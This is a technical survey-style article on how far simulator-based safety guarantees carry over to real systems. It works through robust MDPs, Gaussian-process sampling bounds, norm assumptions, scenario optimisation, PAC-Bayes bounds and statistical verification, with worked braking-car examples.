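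In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024; ICLR 2025), Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues presented what they called the first algorithm guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy for this problem. The algorithm sets a performance target, finds the requirement that the current policy violates most in its worst simulator, and adjusts the policy to reduce that violation. It then raises or lowers the target and repeats. In tests with five randomly generated simulators and five constraints, it quickly found policies that met the constraints.

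The guarantee was wrong, and the paper now has an erratum. One step of the proof replaced a set with the set of all mixtures of its members. The numbers −1 and 1 show the error, because each has size 1 but their average is 0. Assuming that whatever lies between two simulators must behave like them is a similar mistake.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, give a counterexample with three states, two actions and two simulators. A policy that always takes the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always taking the first would reduce it to 0.1. But every small change to the worse policy raises its worst-case cost, so an algorithm that improves by small steps stays close to it. They explain that this can happen when reducing the cost in different worst-case simulators requires conflicting changes to the policy.

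They also prove that finding a near-optimal policy for a finite list of simulators is NP-hard, although evaluating a given policy is easy. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve the problem in general unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. With several safety constraints, even deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, whether or not the set is rectangular. A single constraint is easier if the set is rectangular, because the designer can use the robust recursion to find the lowest achievable worst-case cost and compare it with the budget.

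The guarantee still holds for any policy that passes in every simulator, whether the designer trained it by domain randomization or wrote it by hand. But if training produces no passing policy, the designer can't conclude that no safe policy exists. These hardness results also concern policies that respond only to the current state, and a policy that identifies the true simulator may do better.

### Grounds for believing that reality is in the set

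The main objection to this view, raised by the sceptic, is that nothing inside the family can show that it contains the real system. Real data can show that the system is outside the family, as the harmless test stop from 5 m/s would, but agreement with the data does not prove that the system is inside it, because an effect missing from the simulators may appear only under untested conditions.

Defenders can answer that engineers often have independent reasons for their ranges. A van's loaded weight is at least its empty weight, and a weighbridge can confirm that it is below a legal limit. If a supplier tests every brake unit and scraps any that takes longer than 0.3 s to act, the designer has an upper bound on the delay. These limits come from scales and test benches, which avoids the circularity of inferring them from the simulators. The guarantee can still be zero-shot, since nobody has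 driven the vehicle on the real road.

The safety margins for such bounds add up. Allowing for friction as low as 0.5 and a delay of up to 0.3 s gives a stopping distance of 13.2 m. Allowing also for a speedometer that reads up to 0.5 m/s too low raises this to 14.4 m, although the real car needs only 11.5 m. All three worst values will rarely occur together, but a guarantee that holds with certainty has to cover that case.

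Where no such limits exist, the designer can build the set from data. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, in a paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a recorded history of the system to construct a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability, 1 − β. They then look for the policy with the best worst case over that region. An exercise in Grand-Clément shows that the real system does at least as well as the calculated worst case with at least the probability that the set contains the real dynamics. The guarantee is then probabilistic, and it is no longer zero-shot if the history comes from the real environment.

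More data cannot correct a model that lacks a relevant variable. Suppose two cars are at the same position and both travel at 8 m/s, but one driver pressed the brake 0.1 s ago and the other 0.4 s ago. If the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the first car keeps its speed for now and the second is already slowing down. No model based only on position and speed can describe both. As the recordings accumulate, the confidence region shrinks around an average of the two behaviours, which is wrong for each car. Adding the time since the brake command to the state solves the problem, but a designer would need to suspect a delay before adding it.

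The case that the family contains the real system is therefore strongest for machines with a few well-understood parts that can be measured separately. Even for these machines, a tolerance describes a part only as it was when tested. If wear lengthens the brake delay from 0.3 to 0.4 s, the car may need 14.2 m to stop on a road with friction 0.5, and a plan that allows 13.2 m is no longer safe. The designer has to include wear in the family from the start or have the brakes retested regularly.

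## The view that some simulator is close to the real system

A less strict view is that the real dynamics need not belong to the family of simulators. It is enough that at least one simulator lies within a known distance ζ of them, provided that the designer lowers the budget by a matching margin. For example, suppose a family allows for brake delays of at most 0.30 s, and wear raises the real delay from 0.30 s to 0.31 s. A guarantee that depends on membership no longer applies, even though the extra delay adds only 10 cm to the stopping distance at 10 m/s.

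The argument has two premises. Some simulator pᵢ is within ζ of p⋆, and any two dynamics within ζ of each other give the policy costs that differ by at most m. If the policy satisfies C(π, pᵢ) ≤ d − m in every simulator, then for the close one

C(π, p⋆) ≤ C(π, pᵢ) + m ≤ d.

The designer doesn't need to know which simulator is close to the real system, because the policy passes in all of them. But the policy must pass with a margin. In the three-state example from As and colleagues, a policy with no margin broke its budget even though every simulator was within 0.05 of reality.

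### Covering a range of friction values

From 10 m/s, the car with prompt brakes stops in 5.1/μ metres. This distance changes with friction at a rate of 5.1/μ² metres per unit of μ, so it changes fastest where friction is lowest. At μ = 0.4 the rate is about 32 m per unit, so on two roads with μ of at least 0.4 whose friction differs by 0.01, the stopping distances differ by at most 0.32 m.

Suppose the real friction lies between 0.4 and 0.9. The designer divides this range into five equal strips and puts a simulator in the middle of each, at 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. Every possible friction value is then within 0.05 of a simulator, so a margin of 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 m is enough.

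| Simulators | Farthest a road can be from one | Margin | Longest simulated stop | Braking distance that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.59 m | 11.33 m | 12.92 m |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.16 m | 12.58 m | 12.74 m |

Stopping on the most slippery road in the range takes 12.74 m, so a designer using five simulators allows 18 cm more than necessary, and one using fifty allows almost no excess. A designer who knows that low friction is always worst could use one simulator, with friction set to 0.4, and no margin. The covering argument is for designers who don't know where the worst case lies. They only need a limit on how fast the stopping distance can change between simulators.

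The same method can allow for an effect that no friction value reproduces, such as a delay in the brakes. The designer doesn't have to simulate the delay, but must know how much stopping distance it can add. If the brakes may act up to 0.01 s late, the designer adds 0.1 m to the margin. If they may act up to 0.3 s late, the designer adds 3 m, and the car has to start braking 15.9 m before the barrier.

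Covering takes many more simulators as the number of unknown parameters grows. With five parameters and ten values of each, the designer needs 10⁵ = 100,000 simulators, and halving the spacing raises that to 3.2 million. These counts assume that five numbers describe everything that might be wrong. But a tyre's grip may depend on speed, load and temperature in some unknown way. The unknown is then a whole function, which no finite list of parameters describes exactly.

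### Simulators drawn at random

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, handle an unknown function by drawing simulators at random. Vignola and colleagues adapt their theorem to reinforcement learning. In this version, the designer starts with a base model μ, such as an existing simulator, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The real system follows μ plus an unknown error function and random noise at each step.

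The random functions come from a Gaussian process, which means that each function's values at any finite list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. Common kernels make values at nearby inputs highly correlated, so the functions vary smoothly. Adding one random function per state variable to μ gives a simulator, a complete rule for the next state.

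The linking assumption limits the size of the real error function. For a function built from copies of the kernel, h(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₙk(x, xₙ), the squared norm is

‖h‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

These functions and their limits make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The error function for each state variable is assumed to belong to this space and have a norm of at most B.

If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height a has norm a, and no function with norm B exceeds B anywhere. Abrupt changes also increase the norm. With the squared-exponential kernel, a length scale sets how quickly correlation fades with distance. A function that rises from −1 to 1 over two length scales has a norm of at least 1.5, but one that makes the same rise within a tenth of a length scale has a norm of at least 20. A sudden effect, such as a wheel hitting a kerb, therefore requires a much larger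 B than a gradual one of the same size.

### How many draws are enough

The proof starts with the small-ball probability, written e^(−φ(ζ)), which is the chance that a random function with mean zero stays within ζ of zero at every input. The designer needs a random function that stays within ζ of the unknown error h, which is harder.

A single normal variable Z shows how to get from one to the other. The density of Z at h + u equals its density at u multiplied by e^(−h²/2) · e^(−hu). Over an interval centred on zero, the factors e^(−hu) and e^(hu) at opposite points average to cosh(hu), which is never below 1. Therefore

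P(|Z − h| < ζ) ≥ e^(−h²/2) · P(|Z| < ζ).

For h = 1 and ζ = 0.1, the left side is 4.84% and the right side is 4.83%. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (van der Vaart and van Zanten, 2008) gives the same inequality for random functions, with the norm ‖h‖ in place of h. The rest of the proof takes four steps.

1. Since ‖h‖ ≤ B, one random function is within ζ of the real error everywhere with probability at least e^(−(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).
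2. A simulator needs a close function for each of its dₓ state variables. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the simulator is close with probability at least q = e^(−dₓ(B²/2 + φ(ζ))).
3. The chance that M independent simulators all miss is at most (1 − q)^M.
4. This chance is at most δ if M ≥ log δ / log(1 − q).

Written out in full, the condition is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−dₓ(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))).

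The table shows what this means for δ = 0.05, B = 1 and φ(ζ) = 2.

| State variables | Guaranteed chance that one draw is close | Simulators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 35 |
| 2 | 0.67% | 444 |
| 4 | 0.0045% | about 66,000 |
| 7 | 0.0000025% | about 120 million |

More confidence is cheap by comparison. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0025 only doubles M.

The effect of a smaller ζ depends on the kernel. Let r be the number of inputs, counting both state variables and actions. Prajapat and colleagues use these limits, in which C is a constant:

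- For the squared-exponential kernel, whose random functions are very smooth, φ(ζ) ≤ C(log(1/ζ))^(1+r).
- For Matérn kernels, whose random functions are rougher when the parameter ν is small, φ(ζ) ≤ C(1/ζ)^(r/ν).

With two inputs, reducing ζ from 0.001 to 0.000001 multiplies the first limit by 8. With ν = 2.5, the same reduction multiplies the second limit by about 250. Since φ appears in an exponent, M grows much faster than either limit.

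Random draws save the designer from constructing a grid of functions, but they do not reduce the number of functions needed. Suppose a collection contains functions of norm at most 1, and every two differ by at least ζ somewhere. Balls of radius ζ/2 around them do not overlap, and by the inequality above, a random function lands in each ball with probability at least e^(−1/2 − φ(ζ/2)). These probabilities add up to at most 1, so the collection has at most e^(1/2 + φ(ζ/2)) members. Van der Vaart and van Zanten also describe results in the other direction. For well-behaved kernels, a space that takes many balls to cover has a large φ, and random sampling takes many draws.

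### Why the margin grows with the length of a run

Suppose a run has T steps, each costing at most C_max, and the random noise in each state variable has standard deviation σ_w. The margin that Vignola and colleagues prove sufficient is

m = ζ √dₓ T² C_max / σ_w.

When the real system and the close simulator are in the same state, each of the dₓ predictions may be off by up to ζ, so the two predicted next states are at most ζ√dₓ apart. Noise spreads each prediction into a bell curve of width σ_w. If the gap is small compared with the noise, the curves overlap almost completely, and a step in one system can nearly always be matched with an identical step in the other. The chance that the two runs diverge at a given step is at most ζ√dₓ/σ_w.

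Once the simulator and the real system diverge, their remaining costs can differ by at most T·C_max. They have T opportunities to diverge, so the formula multiplies this bound by another factor of T.

With four state variables, 100 steps, C_max = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, a distance of ζ = 0.001 gives a margin of 200. The largest possible cost of a run is 100, so no policy could pass. With ζ = 0.00001 the margin is 2, which may be acceptable. Doubling the length of the run quadruples the margin but doubles the largest possible cost. At ζ = 0.001, the margin exceeds the largest possible cost in any run of more than 50 steps.

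The constant in the formula is loose. The margin would shrink about fivefold if the calculation counted only the steps that remain after the runs diverge and used the exact overlap of two bell curves, but it would still grow with T².

A smaller ζ shrinks the margin but increases the number of simulators, M. Suppose the system above also has two actions, so that r = 6, and that φ is 2 at ζ = 0.001 and grows in line with the squared-exponential limit. Reducing ζ to 0.00001 then raises φ to about 71 and M to more than 10¹²⁵. This number is finite, consistent with the theorem, but no computer could run that many simulators.

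### Keeping every state within limits

The margin has noise in its denominator because noise hides small errors. As the noise shrinks, the margin grows without limit, so a nearly noiseless machine requires a different argument. Prajapat and colleagues give one for a stricter kind of safety, which requires every state to stay within limits rather than only a good average. They assume a known bound on the noise and a known constant L such that two states a distance s apart are at most Ls apart after one step under the same action.

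Suppose the close simulator's error plus the noise is at most e in one step, and each step multiplies the distance between two nearby paths by at most L. After k steps, the real path is then at most e(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)) from the simulated one. With L = 0.96, the value in the paper's pendulum simulation, earlier errors shrink at each step and the total never exceeds 25e. With L = 1.0016, as in its car simulation, the bound reaches about 53e after 51 steps. With L = 1.1, it would be about 1,280e after the same number of steps. A feedback controller can lower L by pulling nearby paths together, so it can reduce the safety margin needed as well as steer the machine.

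The designer simulates the planned actions in every simulator and surrounds each path with balls of the calculated radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, the real path stays inside the union of these balls. If the union avoids the obstacles, the plan is safe with at least that probability.

### Discarding refuted simulators

In the method of Prajapat and colleagues, the controller plans at every step a sequence of actions that is safe in all the remaining simulators, applies only the first action and measures the resulting state. It then compares two predictions from each simulator, the one made before the step and a new one that starts from the measured state.

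If a simulator is within ζ of the real dynamics, its predictions can be inconsistent with one another by at most an amount set by ζ, L and the noise bound. The controller discards every simulator that exceeds this amount. It never discards the close simulator, so the guarantee still holds, and the plan has to avoid fewer dangers that don't exist in the real system. Discarding also ensures that if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

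If the controller discarded its last remaining simulator, the designer would learn that the draw had been unlucky or that an assumption was false. The designer cannot conclude from surviving simulators that the draw was good and the assumptions true, because the machine may not yet have visited the conditions in which those simulators are wrong.

Vignola and colleagues keep all M simulators. After each run, they use the data to calculate a band around the model's predictions that should contain the real dynamics, and they clip every simulator to that band. If the band does contain the real dynamics, clipping never moves a simulator further from them. The guarantee can fail if none of the sampled simulators was close to the real system or if any band misses the real dynamics. Each of these has probability at most δ, so the guarantee holds for all runs together with probability at least 1 −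 2δ.

### What the experiments used

Prajapat and colleagues tested their method only in simulation. In one test, a car makes an evasive lane change lasting 51 steps of 0.06 s. The controller is given the effect of acceleration on speed but has to learn from 45 noise-free measurements how heading and steering angle move the car. The researchers drew 200, 20,000 and 20 million simulators, and for each number calculated the region that contains the car with 99% confidence. The region shrank as the number of simulators rose, and with enough of them it fitted inside the track.

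An earlier method, which lets the model's error take a new worst-case value at every step, produced a region that grew exponentially and became too large to compute beyond 14 steps. The sampled simulators avoid this because each has one fixed error function for the whole run. The same difference made the state-by-state worst case so pessimistic for the delivery robot. But the lane change tests the region, not the planner, because the researchers had optimised the steering on the true dynamics.

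In the other test, the controller had to bring a pendulum to rest upright without exceeding a speed limit. It had 36 measurements, a tolerance of 0.002 and a required confidence of 99.9%. Only 70 simulators were needed, which corresponds to a chance of about 9% that any one draw is close. The number was small because the unknown function had two inputs and the measurements had already determined most of it. The controller succeeded, but each planning step took about 105 ms on a server with a graphics card, seven times the 15 ms between its decisions.

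In both tests, the researchers estimated φ by drawing functions and counting how many stayed within the tolerance of the mean. The stated confidence does not include the error in that estimate.

Vignola and colleagues used far fewer simulators than their theorem requires, fixing M at 30 to match the amount of computation used by an earlier method. They tested the policy on two standard simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. Over five repetitions of each task, the policy stayed within its budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model exceeded the budget in both tasks.

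For the cart and pole, which have four state variables, the theorem requires about 66,000 simulators with the illustrative values B = 1 and φ = 2. With 30 simulators, the guaranteed probability that at least one is close is only 0.14%. The main runs also did not meet the theorem's conditions because they drew a new random error at every step instead of keeping one error function for the whole run. In a separate comparison, the version with fixed functions drawn in advance also had no violations. Redrawing the functions after each episode led to small violations with the cart, averaging 0.025 against a budget of 1.5 on the strictest measure.

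The same researchers tried the idea on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a target behind a pile of tyres. They measured safety by the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and set a limit of 15, which allowed light contact. They replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks, each trained to predict the car's motion. They first recorded 25,000 real transitions under a safe but mediocre policy, which is about seven minutes of driving at 60 measurements per second. The car then learned for 75 episodes, and they repeated the experiment three times.

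The policy improved on the initial one and stayed within budget throughout. A version that used only the average of the cost estimates had higher costs during training. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not cover neural networks. For a car with seven state variables, again with B = 1 and φ = 2, the formula for Gaussian processes would give about 120 million simulators, whereas they used five.

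Three repetitions with one car are good evidence that it helps to require safety in several models at once, but they cannot establish a low probability of failure. The experiment also did not test simulation alone, since the models had learned from real driving.

A few simulators can be enough in practice because the theorem's condition is stronger than safety requires. It requires one simulator to be accurate for every state and action, including those the policy never visits, but a policy is also safe if some simulator is wrong in the pessimistic direction. For the car with prompt brakes, a single simulator with friction 0.4 is enough to ensure safety on every road in the range, even though it models most of them poorly. The number of simulators in the theorem is sufficient for any error function of norm B, and most error functions are easier to guard against than the worst one. However,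 a designer who uses 30 simulators for these reasons is relying on experience with similar machines and no longer has the guarantee.

### A fixed system and random simulators

In this approach, the real dynamics are fixed and only the designer's choice of simulators is random. The 5% risk is the chance of drawing an unlucky set. The guarantee covers this particular machine, whereas scenario optimisation and related statistical methods treat the real system as one more random draw from the distribution that produced the simulators.

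Papers on safe learning use both assumptions, sometimes as alternatives. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) gives one proof that assumes a limit on the norm and another that assumes the unknown function comes from the Gaussian process. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) includes a test in which the true dynamics are drawn at random, and checks the stated probability as a proportion of 10,000 possible functions.

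The two assumptions usually exclude each other. For the common kernels, a function drawn from a Gaussian process is almost certainly too rough to belong to the kernel's space, so no finite B bounds its norm. The simulators are therefore rougher than the real error function is assumed to be. This does not affect the theorem, which only requires one simulator to stay within ζ of the real error function.

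### Where B comes from

All these results depend on an upper limit on the norm, which no simulator can provide. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined the same assumption in algorithms that tune a machine by trying one setting at a time and are supposed never to try an unsafe one. They found no way to derive a numerical limit from realistic knowledge, except in trivial cases. The known formulas that use finitely many values of a function give only lower limits on its norm, because the function may have a spike between the measured points, however many the designer measures.

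An incorrect limit can be dangerous. Fiedler and colleagues created a test function with a norm of 10 and ran the algorithm on it 10,000 times with a permitted failure rate of 1%. With the correct norm, it never tried an unsafe setting. When they gave it a norm of 2.5 instead, it did in 1,338 runs, more than 13 times the permitted number. When they used a common rule of thumb that doesn't involve the norm, 2,862 runs had unsafe settings.

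Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the algorithm may then find nothing it can safely try, and that nobody knows what value counts as large for an unfamiliar function. The problem is worse when the designer has to draw simulators, because raising B from 2.5 to 10 multiplies M by about 10²⁰ for a single state variable.

Vignola and colleagues answer that their method works with any source of prior knowledge, including a simulator, as long as a meaningful limit on its error is available. They also describe this assumption as standard in the field. They are right that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as the sceptic also argues. But their answer does not give the designer a value for B, and the assumption's use in many papers is no reason to believe it holds for a particular machine.

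Some researchers try to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does not require a tight limit on the norm in advance, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proves safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. Finite data alone cannot rule out a spike, so any such proof needs a further assumption about the function. The data also have to come from the real system, so the guarantee is no longer zero-shot.

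Fiedler and colleagues prefer to replace the norm with quantities that engineers already use, a limit L on the slope of the unknown function and a limit E on the measurement noise. If a tested setting x′ gave a measured performance y, the performance at any other setting x is at least

y − E − L|x − x′|.

The algorithm may try x if this number is above the safety threshold. The guarantee is certain, by the same reasoning as for the braking car, where the slope was 32 m per unit of friction. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that slopes are about as hard to estimate as norms. That objection is reasonable when the function can be learned only from data. For the braking car, however, the slope follows from the laws of motion, and closeness to a simulator is most credible in cases like this.

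For the car with late brakes, no value of B is large enough if the state leaves out the time since the brake command, because the error then depends on that time as well as on the state and action. Vignola and colleagues had the same problem with their race car, whose motors and tracking cameras cause delays, and reduced it by giving the networks the last five measurements and commands. At 60 measurements per second, five span about 0.08 s, while a delay of 0.3 s would require 18.

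## The view that the real system is one more draw from the same distribution

A designer who does not know how far the real environment might be from the simulators can instead assume that the real dynamics p⋆ and the simulators are all independent draws from the same distribution D. A policy that is safe in enough of the simulators is then probably safe in most environments that D can produce, and the real environment is one more draw from D.

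The argument does not require limits on norms or slopes. The dynamics may change abruptly or differ in structure between simulators, as long as the designer can run the policy in each simulator and check whether it stays within its budget.

### Counting passes and failures

Let r be the policy's risk, meaning the probability that it exceeds its budget in an environment drawn from D. The policy passes in one random simulator with probability 1 − r, and in N independent ones with probability (1 − r)^N. If r is above a chosen level ε, the probability of N passes is below (1 − ε)^N. To keep this chance of a mistake at or below β, the designer needs

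N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

With β = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, N is 299. If the risk were above 1%, 299 passes in a row would happen less than 5% of the time, so a designer who sees them can be 95% confident that the risk is at most 1%.

A test can also allow some failures. The chance that a policy with risk ε fails in at most k of N simulators is

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i simulators out of N. The designer makes N large enough to bring this sum down to β.

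| Risk level | Confidence level | Failures allowed | Fresh simulators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0 | 299 |
| 1% | 95% | 1 | 473 |
| 1% | 99% | 0 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0 | 2,995 |

The designer has to choose a row before testing. Someone who plans for 299 simulators but continues to 473 after seeing one failure gives the policy a second chance to pass. This raises the probability of wrongly passing a policy with a risk just above 1% from 5% to nearly 8%.

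These numbers do not depend on the size of the system. The previous approach, where random simulators had to land close to a fixed real system, could need about 66,000 simulators for a system with four state variables. Here 299 are enough, whether the system has four state variables or four thousand.

If friction in the braking car example is uniformly distributed under D between 0.4 and 0.9, and the brakes act at once, a plan to brake 12.5 m before the barrier fails when friction is below 0.408. This happens in 1.5% of cases, so the plan has less than a 1% chance of passing in all 299 simulators. Braking at 12.7 m lowers the risk to 0.3%, well within the limit, but the plan still has only a 45% chance of passing. To be fairly sure of passing, the designer needs either a policy much safer than the stated risk level or a larger test that tolerates a few failures.

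The owner of a single car may prefer one probability to two separate percentages. If a policy has probability r of failing in any one environment drawn from the distribution, the probability that it passes in all 299 simulators and then fails in the real environment is r(1 − r)^299. This is at most about 0.12% for any r, because a high-risk policy rarely passes in every simulator and a low-risk policy rarely fails afterwards.

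### Why training uses up simulators

This assumes that the designer chose the policy before drawing the simulators. Suppose instead that the designer has 1,000 candidate policies, each with a true risk of 2%, and tries them all on the same 299 simulators. Each has a 0.24% chance of passing. If the candidates fail independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one passes, in which case the designer would certify a policy with twice the permitted risk.

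A simple correction is to divide β by the number of candidates. The designer then needs 986 simulators for 1,000 candidates and 1,673 for a million. But a neural network's weights are continuous, so they have infinitely many possible settings, and this correction gives no finite number of simulators.

Policies with memory are especially prone to overfitting. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a policy with unlimited memory can do best on the sampled environments but worse on new ones. Such a policy can learn to recognise each training simulator and respond to it individually, which doesn't help in an environment it wasn't trained on.

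The easiest remedy is to draw new simulators for the final test, since running a program another 299 times is usually easy. Reusing the training simulators is worth the trouble when each one is expensive to build, for example because engineers have to survey a real site.

### The scenario approach

When a policy has only a few adjustable numbers, the designer can tune and certify it on the same simulators. Suppose the car's designer draws 299 simulators and sets the braking distance to the longest stopping distance among them. That distance is enough in all 299 by construction, yet the earlier bound still holds. More than 1% of environments can need a longer distance only if all 299 draws missed the most demanding 1%, which has probability 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

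Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The scenario approach to robust control design*, developed this idea for problems with several decision variables. The designer minimises a linear objective subject to one constraint for each random draw. The constraints must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. Many control problems of this type are NP-hard if the constraint must hold in every possible environment. Calafiore and Campi showed that they can be solved in polynomial time if the constraint may fail in a small share of environments. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009) describe the designer as giving up robustness in all situations for robustness in a large majority, and deciding how large that majority must be.

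The proof relies on the fact that in a convex problem with ten decision variables, at most ten of the draws determine the solution, and deleting any other draw would not change it. The remaining draws therefore act much like fresh tests. Nobody knows beforehand which ten will matter, so an early bound multiplied the probability of passing N − 10 tests by the number of ways to choose ten draws out of N.

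Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, replaced this bound with one that nobody can improve in general. The probability that the solution's risk exceeds ε is at most the binomial sum given above, where k is now one less than the number of decision variables. Each extra variable therefore raises the required number of draws as much as one extra failure by a fixed policy does, and a problem with two variables needs 473 draws. For ten variables, a risk of 1% and a confidence of 99.999%, the theorem requires 2,942 draws, compared with 8,675 under the older bound.

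Engineers still use the theorem. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) applies it to controllers that plan ahead, and *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) combines it with separate tests of the solution.

The theorem is of little use for neural networks. The safety constraints are rarely convex in a network's weights, so it usually does not apply. Even if it did, a network with 10,000 weights would need just over a million simulators to bound the risk at 1% with 95% confidence.

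### PAC-Bayes bounds

*PAC-Bayes Control* uses a bound that depends on how far training has moved the policy and not on how many weights it has. Before drawing any environments, the designer chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior. Training replaces it with another distribution, P, and the robot follows a policy drawn at random from P. For costs between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N training environments,

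average cost over D ≤ average training cost + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N].

KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(P/P₀). It is zero if training leaves the distribution over policies unchanged. If the prior spreads its weight equally over 50 policies and training selects one of them, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9. With 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root then adds 0.08 to the training cost. With a million policies, it would add 0.11 instead of 0.08.

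Training minimises the right-hand side of the bound, so it moves away from the prior only when this reduces the training cost by more than it increases the penalty. The bound still holds if the prior is a poor guess, but it is looser.

In the main simulated test, a wheeled robot with a distance sensor had to cross a field of 20 to 40 cylinders. The researchers assigned a loss of 1 to a collision, chose among 50 steering rules and set the confidence level at 99%. They then estimated the true collision rate from 100,000 new fields.

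| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The method also worked with a neural network that controlled where a simulated robot arm grasped an object. Training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%, and the arm lifted 82% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty lifted 78% and had no guarantee.

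The researchers also flew a small real drone among obstacles. Training in 1,000 simulated obstacle fields gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. This result is consistent with the guarantee, but it would also not be very surprising from a drone with a true success rate of only 72%.

The flights are also weaker evidence about the sim-to-real gap than they may seem. The researchers had fitted the simulator's motion model to measurements of the same drone, and even in the real flights, a computer generated the distance readings from motion-capture positions. The environments differed in where the obstacles stood, so the guarantee covers new layouts but not errors in the motion model.

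### Environments known only from sample runs

The results so far assume that the designer can tell for certain whether a policy passes in a given simulator. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) drops this assumption. It studies uncertain parametric Markov decision processes, in which the transition probabilities depend on parameters such as wind strength, and the parameters follow an unknown distribution. Earlier work by Rickard and colleagues on the same model assumed that the designer knows each sampled environment exactly. Schnitzer and colleagues require only recorded runs from each environment.

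1. Divide the sampled environments into a training set and a verification set.
2. Train a policy on the training set by any method.
3. In each verification environment, estimate every transition probability from the recorded runs and put an interval around it. The intervals are wide enough that all of them hold together with probability 1 − γ.
4. Calculate the policy's worst performance over all the models that the intervals allow, using the robust recursion that chooses a worst case for each state.
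5. Take the lowest result among the verification environments as the certified level, and bound the risk that the policy does worse than this in a new environment.

With γ = 0.0001 and 300 verification environments, the chance that every interval model is correct is only 97%, which is too low for a guarantee at 99% confidence. In its last step, the theorem therefore allows for a few incorrect models and counts their environments as failures in the binomial sum. The resulting risk bound is 2.7%, compared with 1.5% if the designer knew all 300 environments exactly.

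Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on six standard problems, using up to a million runs per environment. They estimated the true risk in 1,000 new environments. The table shows five of the problems.

| Problem and measure | Worst true result in verification | Certified level | Risk bound | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone: chance of reaching the goal | 0.711 | 0.710 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
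| Aircraft: chance of avoiding a collision | 0.595 | 0.590 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Exploring vehicle: chance of reaching the goal | 0.785 | 0.777 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| Betting game: expected final coins | 30.78 | 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Chain: expected steps to the end | 127.2 | 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% |

The sixth problem, a communication protocol, had only 150 verification environments, and its risk bound was 5.5%.

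A few unusual environments can lower the certified level, so the designer can discard the worst k and certify the next lowest result. This raises the risk bound from 2.7% to 5.2% when five environments are discarded, and to 7.5% when ten are. For the drone, the observed risk also rose, to 2.3% with five discarded and 5.7% with ten.

The guarantee also holds for bad policies. Schnitzer and colleagues trained one set of policies on merged intervals and another by reinforcement learning aimed at the worst training environment. On the vehicle problem, the reinforcement learning policy reached its goal with probability only 0.0002 in the worst environment, and the method certified that figure. On the chain problem, reinforcement learning did far better, needing 127 steps where the merged-interval policy needed 485. Merged intervals can make a policy too cautious for the same reason as the state-by-state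 check of the delivery robot.

Schnitzer and colleagues chose the parameter distributions themselves and drew the 1,000 test environments from them. For the exploring vehicle, for instance, they drew one of the two communication parameters uniformly from between 0.75 and 0.95. The low observed risks therefore confirm that the bounds work when the assumption about D is true, but not that the assumption is true of any real drone or vehicle.

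### A certificate for starting states and noise

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) statistically test policies and then run them on real machines. Their certificate has a 1% risk level and a 99% confidence level. Reaching those levels takes 459 passes in a row, by the formula for a fixed policy.

Each draw in their method consists of a random starting state, chosen uniformly from a stated region, and a random sequence of disturbances. Every run uses the same simulator, so the dynamics do not vary between draws. The certificate therefore means that in this simulator, at most 1% of starts and disturbances lead the policy to break a safety limit or miss its performance target.

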